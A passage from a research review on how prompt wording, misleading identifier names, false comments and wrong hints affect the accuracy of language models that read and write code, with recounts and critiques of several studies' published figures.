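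This version of Codex was also sensitive to how the description was formatted. When Shirafuji and colleagues presented the same descriptions as comment lines instead of a block of quoted text, its score on 40 exercises fell from 39.9 to 27.9 per cent, often because it kept writing comments. The neutral letters had lowered its score by about the same amount. ChatGPT's score stayed between 88.6 and 90.1 per cent across five layouts of the description, but the researchers did not repeat the renaming test with it.

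### Synonyms and technical terms

Replacing ordinary words with close synonyms seems to do much less. Shirafuji and colleagues tried six pairs on Codex, such as "print" and "output", and found no statistically significant difference for any of them. For two of the pairs they had only two exercises, too few for their test to detect a difference of any size.

Jo, Engelmann and Choi (2025) report a clearer drop in accuracy in *Large Language Models Exhibit Limited Reasoning Ability on Coding Problems*. They took 750 LeetCode problems that GPT-4o had solved and had GPT-4o replace one, two or three keywords with synonyms. In a problem about assigning hats to people, for example, "hats" became "headwear" and "people" became "individuals". GPT-4o then solved 93 per cent of the problems with one keyword replaced, 90.9 per cent with two and 90.7 per cent with three. Jo and colleagues conclude that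 the model relies on familiar wording more than on reasoning.

Chance explains the pattern at least as well. If each new word independently broke 7 per cent of the programs, three would break about 20 per cent, but they broke only 9 per cent. Most of the loss came with the first word, as it would if GPT-4o failed some of these problems on a second attempt, whatever the wording. Jo and colleagues do not report running the unchanged prompts again, so we can't tell how much of the loss this explains. They also left out the 441 problems that GPT-4o had failed, which are the only ones where a synonym could have helped.

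Technical vocabulary is a better test because some people misuse it. In *Substance Beats Style*, Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied prompts by 80 students who had each taken one programming course. They made 65 substitutions between standard terms and students' terms, such as "string" and "word", and generated 200 programs per prompt with each of three models. Most substitutions had little effect, and correcting a student's term never produced a reliable gain.

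The substitutions that hurt all three models mostly changed the task. Replacing "list" with "set" changes the requested data type, and if the prompt asks for a function that prints its result instead of returning it, that function fails the tests. A model that writes what these prompts request has read them correctly.

Missing information mattered far more. For each task, Lucchetti and colleagues listed the facts a prompt should contain, such as the need to round a bill to two decimal places. With Codex, students' final prompts succeeded 90 per cent of the time when every fact was present and 29 per cent when at least one was missing. With GPT-4o, the figures were 86 and 46 per cent. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of missing information, because the researchers drew up the lists partly by looking at what successful prompts contained. Students who include every fact may also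 write better prompts in other ways.

In one of the exceptions, the prompt contained every fact the model needed, but a name still seems to have caused the failure. The task was to add up the masses of the planets in a collection, and the parameter was called `planets`. The student wrote "if the key is a planet", and the model turned this into `if key in planets`, which is true of everything in the collection. The student's vocabulary was fine, but a different parameter name might have prevented the error. The study did not test domain nouns such as "currency", so they could have stronger effects than the weak ones it found for technical terms.

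### A new subject or a story

Some rewordings replace the whole setting of a task. In *Chain-of-Code Collapse*, Roh, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) wrote new versions of 100 LeetCode problems from LiveCodeBench. One version told the problem as a story, and another moved it to a new subject, so that an "array of integers" might become "daily revenue". Others turned it into a game, changed the examples or added irrelevant constraints. The abstract reports changes in accuracy from −42.1 to +35.3 per cent.

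Those figures are hard to trust. The main results table includes a larger drop, of 54.3 points, and its totals conflict with the paper's results by difficulty. The original scores imply 33 easy, 50 medium and 17 hard problems, so we can add up the problems solved in each group. Our table compares the published changes with this recount, in percentage points. A dash means the published breakdown does not fit those problem counts.

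| Model | Original score | Story, published | Story, recount | New subject, published | New subject, recount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95 | +2.4 | −1 | −5.2 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90 | −26.6 | −49 | −54.3 | – |
| DeepSeek 14B | 88 | +3.2 | −7 | −12.5 | −34 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83 | +7.4 | −3 | −10.5 | – |
| DeepSeek 7B | 71 | +12.0 | −4 | −12.7 | −34 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 59 | +20.7 | +2 | +9.3 | – |
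| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 54 | +16.5 | −6 | +1.3 | −22 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 40 | +17.7 | −6 | −2.0 | −20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19 | +25.7 | +3 | +3.0 | −11 |

Stories helped eight of the nine models in the published totals but only two in the recount, by 2 and 3 points. The largest published gain, Llama's 35.3 points with altered examples, falls to 12 in the recount. This may be because the published totals for altered prompts count individual tests, since a score such as 97.37 per cent can't come from 100 problems that each pass or fail. A program that passes some of its tests would then get partial credit on an altered prompt but none on the original, which would make every rewording look better than it was.

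The quality of the rewordings is also doubtful. Llama 3.1 8B, which solved only 19 of the 100 original problems, wrote them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated from 1 to 10 how well each kind preserved the task's logic. Stories averaged 8.89, new subjects 7.07 and irrelevant constraints 3.82. The low score for constraints makes sense, because a false statement that the input is a palindrome can justify a program that works only on palindromes. Some of the harm from new subjects may also come from faulty rewriting.

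Claude's collapse probably has a separate cause. In the recount, it lost 49 to 64 points under every alteration except the new subject, which can't be recounted, while the other models lost at most 7 with stories. Claude Sonnet 4, a later model, lost only 1.2 points on LiveCodeBench with Akli and colleagues' vaguer wording. Roh and colleagues suggest that Claude retrieves programs from surface patterns. But in the failure they print, the program starts reading a passenger's age one character too late, which looks like an ordinary mistake.

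Stories did better when a stronger model wrote them. In *StoryCoder* (Jang, Han and Yoo, 2026), a model first picks a type of algorithm and a genre, then retells the problem in that genre, including its constraints and examples. The same model or another one then writes the program. The table shows the share of 175 LiveCodeBench problems that at least one of ten programs solved. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all the stories.

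| Prompts used for the ten programs | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Average of eight open models |
|---|---|---|
| Original, repeated | 26.9% | 26.4% |
| Paraphrases | 26.9% | 27.2% |
| Stories, no algorithm or genre chosen first | 31.4% | 30.7% |
| Stories, full method | 33.1% | 32.2% |

Paraphrasing did almost nothing, so the benefit can't come from new words alone. Gemini solves about twice as many of these problems as the average open model, and its stories may pass on some of its understanding. With stories by Gemma 2 27B, a much weaker solver, the average rose only to 28.9 per cent. Gemini's own score rose from 53.1 to 57.1 per cent when it used its own stories. However, the paper elsewhere gives Gemini's score with the original prompt as 49.7 per cent, a discrepancy nearly as large as the gain.

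The open models did better on average when they saw the original wording as well as the story. With five programs per problem, they averaged 30.0 per cent with both and 28.1 per cent with the story alone. Hiding the original should have helped if its misleading words caused many of the failures, but the story may also have lost details that the original supplied.

Models solved fewer problems when Jang and colleagues forced the stories into unsuitable genres, such as a tax return or an obituary, than when the story writer chose the genre. Removing a story can also help. Shirafuji and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Codex improved by 8.13 per cent after researchers cut characters and background from the descriptions. The effect of stories therefore varies, and newer models gain little from them. With five programs per problem, adding stories let Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solve one more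 of the 175 problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 three more and GPT-5.4 mini four more.

### Why rewording every prompt gains little

Rewording every prompt adds the repairs and subtracts the breakages:

problems solved afterwards = problems solved before + repairs − breakages

In Akli and colleagues' LiveCodeBench results, vaguer wording fixed about as many solutions as it broke. Even Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which had the best ratio of fixes to breakages, improved only from about 216 of 1,055 problems solved to 233.

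A user who keeps both programs can do better, because the original is still available if the reworded prompt produces a broken one. Someone who always picked the right program would solve 216 + 52 = 268 problems with the Qwen model, or 25.4 per cent instead of 20.5. The average gain across the ten models would be about 41 problems.

Picking the right program requires testing the candidates. Always using the vaguer prompt gives the right answer on 52 of the 87 problems where only one Qwen program passes, so a selector must be right on more than 60 per cent of them to do better. The worked example in the prompt is often a sufficient test. Running the faulty programs from the currency and road tasks on their examples would have exposed both errors.

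Choosing a program by majority vote is riskier than choosing one with a reliable test. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with enough samples, a majority vote finds the right answer only if it is the model's most common answer. A reliable test can find the right answer even if it appears just once. If a misleading cue affected most of the wordings, the wrong program would win the vote, and adding more votes would not correct the error.

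### A second wording or a second try?

To be judged fairly, 268 should be compared with the number of problems the Qwen model would solve with two tries at the original prompt. Greedy decoding gives the same program both times, so the second try requires sampling. According to *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024), if each program has probability *p* of passing, at least one of *k* passes with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

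Let *p* be the probability with the original wording and *q* the probability with the new one. Two tries at the original succeed with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)², and one try at each wording with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Compared with the average result of using either wording twice, mixing them gains exactly

(*p* − *q*)² / 2

If the wording makes no difference to a problem, *p* equals *q* and the gain is zero. Suppose the original wording never works on one problem and works half the time on another, while the new wording works half the time on the first and never on the second. Two tries with the same wording solve 0.75 problems on average, while one try with each wording solves 1. A second wording is therefore most useful when the first consistently leads the model to the wrong program.

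Akli and colleagues did not sample repeatedly, so *p* and *q* are unknown for their problems. Results from other tasks suggest that a second try at the same prompt could help as much as the new wording. In *Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions* (2026), GLM 4.7 Flash solved 25 per cent of quantum programming tasks with one try and 40 per cent with three. Each extra try at the same prompt adds no more than the one before, so the second try must have added at least half of that 15-point gain, or 7.5 points, compared with the 4.9 points that the second wording added for Qwen. Stronger models improve less with repetition, and Claude Opus 4.7 went only from 85 to 88 per cent with three tries.

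Jang and colleagues found a similar pattern for the same Qwen model on a smaller set of LiveCodeBench problems. Ten tries at the original prompt solved exactly the same share of problems as ten paraphrases. Their stories did better, but not reliably when they drew only one to four programs per problem, so the advantage comes from trying several stories rather than relying on one.

Varying the prompt helps most when the variations suggest different ways to solve the problem. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write 100 programs for each MBPP task and counted the tasks that at least one program solved. The share was 82.1 per cent when they repeated the same prompt, 81.6 per cent when they added lines from a nonsense poem, and 89.9 per cent when they added varied problem-solving instructions. In another of their tests, ideas relevant to the task helped more than rephrasings of it, while unrelated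 ideas and verbatim repetition did not help. A user who knows a suitable algorithm can go further and ask for it by name.

### Can training reduce the effect of names?

Retraining could make it unnecessary for users to reword prompts. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) lists two earlier remedies that made code models more robust to renaming, but doesn't report by how much. Adversarial training, from 2022, trains a model on examples chosen to make it fail, in this case programs with plausible new names. Counterfactual inference, from 2023, tries to separate the useful meaning in a name from its use as a shortcut. Shirafuji and colleagues suggest using more varied variable names in training data, and Jo and colleagues suggest training on reworded prompts, but neither group tested its idea.

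Training on random names would teach a model to rely less on names, which would remove their help as well as their harm. Mouselinos and colleagues found that models do worse without function names, so the lost help could outweigh the avoided harm. It seems more promising to train on pairs of tasks that share a function name but need different methods, as in the experiment proposed for isolating memory. The name would appear equally often with both programs, so the model could choose correctly only by reading the description. It could still use the name when the description left something out.

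How a model learns from such pairs may matter as much as the pairs themselves. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, training a model to imitate reference solutions raised the index of harmful memorisation far more than rewarding it for programs that passed tests, though part of the increase came from a change in the programs' style. Counting how often the model gives the old answer on tasks kept out of training would show whether it had learned to follow the description.

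## Do larger models and models that reason step by step still fall for misleading names?

Misleading names still caused errors in tests published in 2026, but those tests used small or older models. Nobody seems to have published a similar test of the strongest models of late 2026. Greater size or step-by-step reasoning might weaken the effect without any special training, though the early evidence on size was mixed.

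### Swapped built-ins and renamed variables

Python lets a program reassign the names of its built-in functions. After the line `len, print = print, len`, for example, `len` displays a value and `print` gives the length of a list. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, used such swaps to test whether models follow a new definition or the usual meaning. They took 1,000 functions with descriptions from GitHub and put a line before each that swapped two built-ins it used. They then compared the probability a model gave to the original function body, which is wrong after the swap, with the probability it gave to a body with the two names exchanged, which is right.

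Every model scored this way gave the wrong body the higher probability every time. In OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's OPT, two families of general language models, the larger models were more confident in the wrong body. Researchers call this inverse scaling, because models usually improve with size. CodeGen, a family trained on code, showed no clear trend. The larger of two Codex models did better than the smaller, but two models are too few to show a trend.

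The services for GPT-4 and Claude did not report probabilities, so Miceli-Barone and colleagues showed these models both versions and asked which was correct. Guessing would give about 50 per cent, but the Claude models scored between 10 and 18 per cent and OpenAI's chat models scored below 4 per cent, which means the models were systematically picking the familiar program.

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports a more encouraging effect of model size. The researchers tested AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for solving programming contest problems, by replacing up to six variable names in each problem statement with other names from the same problem. In one version, they renamed each variable consistently, so the task kept its meaning. In the other, they picked a new name at each occurrence, so a reader could no longer tell which quantity was which.

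A model with 1 billion parameters solved 13.5 per cent of the original problems, 12.1 per cent after consistent renaming and 10.1 per cent after inconsistent renaming. Consistent renaming hurt larger models less, while inconsistent renaming hurt them more. Neither kind of renaming changed the score of the smallest model, with 300 million parameters, by much, which suggests that it made little use of the relations between variables. A larger drop after inconsistent renaming is therefore a good sign, because it means the model was using those relations.

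Both results can be true because a larger model associates names more strongly with their usual meanings and also follows definitions in the prompt more reliably. Which effect matters more depends on the name. In nearly all Python code `len` means the same thing, while `n` and `m` stand for different quantities in different problems. The odds formula from the discussion of mechanisms illustrates this, here with invented numbers.

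| Model and name | Evidence for the usual meaning | Evidence for the new definition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, `len` | 100 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 20 to 1 for the usual meaning |
| Larger, `len` | 10,000 to 1 | 20 to 1 | 500 to 1 for the usual meaning |
| Smaller, `n` | 3 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 5 to 3 for the new definition |
| Larger, `n` | 3 to 1 | 20 to 1 | 20 to 3 for the new definition |

The larger model uses the definition better in both cases, but with `len` it still becomes more confident in the wrong answer. A function name such as `median` is probably more like `len` than `n`, so increasing model size alone may not help.

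The scoring also favoured AlphaCode. It counted a problem as solved if any of ten programs, chosen from 1,024, was correct, and the system used the worked examples to filter out bad programs. Misleading names could therefore make most of the 1,024 programs wrong without changing the score. The swap test did not allow these extra attempts.

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* also tests whether a model gives the old answer to a changed task. The original task was to find the largest product of two consecutive elements in a list, and 17.1 per cent of the 1-billion-parameter model's programs were correct. When the researchers changed "maximum" to "minimum" in the description, only 0.1 per cent of the programs still solved the original task, so the description clearly affected the model's output. However, the test used a single problem, and the researchers had already removed its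 story, which left few cues to prompt a familiar solution.

Inverse scaling still appears in newer work. In *Code over Words*, Xu, Yin and colleagues tested models in a setting where written rules can change how the world works. They found that larger models can do worse than smaller ones when they have to accept a rule such as "Lava is Safe".

### Names borrowed from another function

Shen and colleagues' completion tests showed that borrowed names do more harm than placeholders. In their September 2026 paper, they also tested whether borrowed names steer models toward a particular wrong answer. A model read a function and chose between a description of it and a description of another function. The borrowed names came from the other function, so they pointed to the wrong description. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

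| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Borrowed names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 92.8 | 81.4 | 52.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6 | 98.6 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0 | 98.6 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.0 | 99.0 | 76.1 |

Three of the four models did as well, or nearly as well, with placeholder names, so they could recognise what the code did without help from its names. They still lost 20 to 25 points when the names were misleading. All four models date from 2024, and the paper tests no model that reasons at length before answering.

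Changing a function name may do more harm than changing other names. When Shen and colleagues replaced one identifier at a time, replacing the function name worsened the summaries most, even though function names occurred only 1.1 times per program on average, about a third as often as parameter names.

In one example from Shen and colleagues, GPT-3.5 received the start of a function that computes the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of a set of numbers from their mean. It finished the function correctly with the original names or placeholders. But when the researchers gave the function the borrowed name `even_odd_count` and renamed the variable holding the mean `even_count`, GPT-3.5 overwrote that variable with a count of the even numbers, counted the odd ones, and returned the difference.

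GPT-3.5 more likely made up a program to fit the name, as Codex seems to have done with `product_plus_2`, than recalled a stored solution. HumanEval has a task called `even_odd_count`, but it asks for the numbers of both even and odd digits in an integer.

Names mattered much less when a few lines of code were enough to determine the answer. Shen and colleagues chose 317 variables whose data type was clear from nearby code, and gave each a name that suggested a different type. Three models' accuracy rose or fell by less than 3 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. But each program had only one misleading name, and the accurate names around it may have helped the models.

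### Students and small models

*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, from June 2026, compares models with people. In an earlier experiment, 50 computer science students predicted the outputs of 20 short functions in Python and JavaScript. The new study gave the same functions to seven models with at most 8 billion parameters, using 21 prompts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the five strongest models and for the students, grouped by self-reported experience.

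| Model or group | Original names | Uninformative names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 63.8 | 64.2 | 51.8 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 45.0 | 44.0 | 34.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.6 | 23.4 | 12.4 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 12.4 | 13.2 | 9.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 9.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 |
| All students | 40.5 | 38.7 | 38.0 |
| Beginners | 34.2 | 26.7 | 26.3 |
| Intermediate | 45.1 | 43.1 | 37.5 |
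| Experts | 40.5 | 44.0 | 55.6 |

The two strongest models, both trained to reason step by step, lost the most from misleading names, at 12.0 and 10.8 points. The weaker models' accuracy was already low, so it had less room to fall. Uninformative names barely affected the two reasoning models, so the harm again came from what the false names suggested. Most of the DeepSeek model's loss was in JavaScript, where its accuracy fell from 58 to 38 per cent, while in Python it fell from 70 to 65. Each language had only ten functions, so a few of them could account for much of this difference.

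Students as a group lost only 2.4 points, and the experts among them improved. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* interprets this as evidence that experts rely on the structure of the code. But these experts were undergraduates, and their percentages correspond to about 17 correct answers out of 42 with the original names and 15 out of 27 with misleading ones. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five.

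Telling a model to reason more carefully did not remove the problem. One prompt included a worked example and an instruction to simulate the code line by line. Compared with a plain request, it raised SmolLM3's accuracy from 25 to 55 per cent with the original names, but accuracy stayed at 25 per cent with misleading ones. The DeepSeek model's accuracy fell from 55 to 45 per cent with misleading names. Each figure comes from 20 answers, so a 10-point difference is only two functions.

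The study also measured how often models gave confident wrong answers, defined as errors in which the model assigned its own words an unusually high average probability. Among functions with misleading names, the rate was 5.0 per cent (10 of 202 answers) when the new names were relatively close in meaning to the old ones and caused the model little uncertainty. It was 10.0 per cent (8 of 80) when the new names were far from the old ones in meaning and accounted for much of the model's uncertainty. These counts are too small to rule out chance, and other ways of grouping the answers gave rates from 1.5 to 8.8 per cent.

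Misleading names did not generally make models more confident in their wrong answers either. Compared with uninformative names, they raised that confidence on 24 problems and lowered it on 26. The model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 usually became more confident in its errors, while SmolLM3 usually became less confident, even though both reason step by step.

### What longer reasoning does

Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) included stronger reasoning models in *CodeCrash*, where models predicted the outputs of 800 programs from CRUXEval and 479 from LiveCodeBench. The only change they made to names was to replace them with placeholders. The misleading text they added was in comments, printed messages and hints that contradicted the code.

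Replacing names with placeholders lowered the scores of 17 ordinary models by an average of 2.4 points on CRUXEval and 8.2 on LiveCodeBench. The functions in CRUXEval are all already called `f`, so renaming removes less information from them. On LiveCodeBench, the three models with the highest original scores lost between 16 and 18 points, while no other model lost more than 11. Stronger models may have lost more because they make better use of names, as the larger AlphaCode models seem to have done with relations between variables. They may also have memorised more of these published programs, as Le and colleagues suspected of the models they tested.

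These models had to answer without writing out any reasoning steps. When Lam and colleagues asked them to reason step by step, false text caused a smaller average relative drop in accuracy.

| False text in the program | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that misdescribe the code | 24.1% | 14.9% |
| Printed messages that misdescribe it | 23.6% | 19.6% |
| A plausible but wrong hint | 19.7% | 6.2% |

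The published version of *CodeCrash* reports overall drops of 23.2 per cent for direct answers and 13.8 per cent with step-by-step reasoning. Half the weight in the overall score goes to structural changes, such as useless extra code, so these figures don't measure misleading language alone.

Lam and colleagues also tested three models trained to reason at length, one of them at two levels of effort. Placeholders, rewritten conditions and useless code together lowered these models' scores by at most 1.8 points, compared with an average of about 14 points for ordinary models answering without step-by-step reasoning. A model that can trace a short program apparently doesn't much need the names in it. The LiveCodeBench results show that false text was more harmful.

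| Model | Original score | Change with false comments | Change with a wrong hint | Average tokens, original | Average tokens, wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | 99.0 | −12.3 | −19.6 | 240 | 330 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 100.0 | −5.6 | −28.4 | 1,084 | 3,767 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.8 | −2.7 | −0.6 | 906 | 2,597 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.0 | −4.6 | −1.0 | 1,518 | 3,713 |

More reasoning improved o3-mini's accuracy when the prompt contained false comments but reduced it when the prompt contained wrong hints. DeepSeek-R1 also wrote nearly three times as much when given a wrong hint, but it almost always reached the right answer. The amount of reasoning therefore doesn't determine whether false text misleads a model. The model also has to use the result of its own calculation when the text contradicts it.

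QwQ-32B sometimes failed to resolve that conflict, and on four of the 479 problems it wrote more than 32,000 tokens. In the case Lam and colleagues describe in detail, it first computed the correct output, then recalculated it repeatedly because the hint contradicted it, and ended by writing "Hmm" thousands of times. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, by contrast, correct answers took about as many tokens with misleading names as with uninformative ones. Wrong hints may lengthen reasoning more than misleading names do because a hint makes an explicit claim that the model can check.

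Warnings only partly help. Lam and colleagues found that telling DeepSeek V3 to ignore comments raised its score with false comments from 70.2 to 82.1 per cent when it reasoned step by step, still well below the 92.1 per cent it scored without false comments. When it answered directly, the warning added only 2 points. Shen and colleagues told models that names might be wrong and had them replace the names with placeholders before summarising the code, which recovered some but not all of the lost quality.

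Shen and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained CodeT5, a small code model, to rely less on names by having it summarise programs with placeholder names. Its score for overlap with human summaries rose from 11.7 to 15.0 on programs with borrowed names, but fell from 22.6 to 20.9 on programs with their original names, which had been helping it.

### From reading code to writing it

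These results apply only partly to writing code, because a model that hasn't written the program yet has no code to trace. It can reason about the description, but if a name has led it to misread the description, it may reason carefully and still write a program for the wrong task.

Worked examples narrow this gap. In the median prompt, a reasoning model could try the sorting program on the example list, detect the wrong result and start again. The prompts in the Codex name-conflict test had no such example, so a model would have to detect the conflict between the name and the description. Reasoning should therefore help most with contest problems, which usually include examples, and least with short requests that contain only a name and a sentence.

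Misleading names seem to affect models when they write code as well as when they read it. The effect appears when models choose a description for finished code, when they complete a partial function, and when Codex writes a function from a request. AlphaCode's renaming results also come from writing code, but they cover only variables that the problem statement defines. The rates of confident errors and the damage from false comments come from tests of reading code, and there is little reason to expect the same figures when a model writes it.

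There is little evidence on reasoning models that write code. Akli and colleagues found that vaguer wording repaired more programs for GPT-5 mini, which reasons before it answers, than for any other model they tested, so its programs still depended on the wording despite the reasoning. However, many of those repairs may be due to chance, because the model can only be run with random sampling.

### The newest models

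Researchers have tested newer models with new names, but not with deliberately misleading ones. When Bisharat and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 specifications with random names, performance dropped slightly or not at all once the grader ignored names. Random names don't suggest a wrong algorithm, so we learn little from this result about how either model would handle a misleading name.

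Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested consistency more broadly in *Humanity's First Exam*, giving 18 models from late 2026 a set of 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The exam is not a coding test, and more than half of the questions include an image. The questions come in families of four close variants, which may differ in names, clause order or visual details.

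On a single try, the top five models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each. They drew six answers per question. If *c* of the six are correct, the chance that four answers chosen from them are all correct is

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

and the score for a family is the product of this quantity over its four variants. One wrong answer in six gives 5/15, so a single slip cuts a family's score to a third even if every other answer is right. The top five models averaged 85.8 per cent on this measure.

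Some of that gap follows from simple arithmetic. If every answer had an independent 97 per cent chance of being correct, a model would get all 16 right only 61 per cent of the time. The actual figure is much higher, so the failures must be concentrated in certain questions. Repeating a question the model reliably answers correctly would therefore reveal little, while a close variant could expose a weakness.

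Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so the gap overstates how unreliable the models are on ordinary easy questions. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much more with text than with images. Both findings suggest that the gap could be smaller for code. But a model that passes a coding task once may fail it on another try or under another function name. Akli and colleagues ran each prompt only once, with greedy decoding, so they couldn't measure how often that happens.
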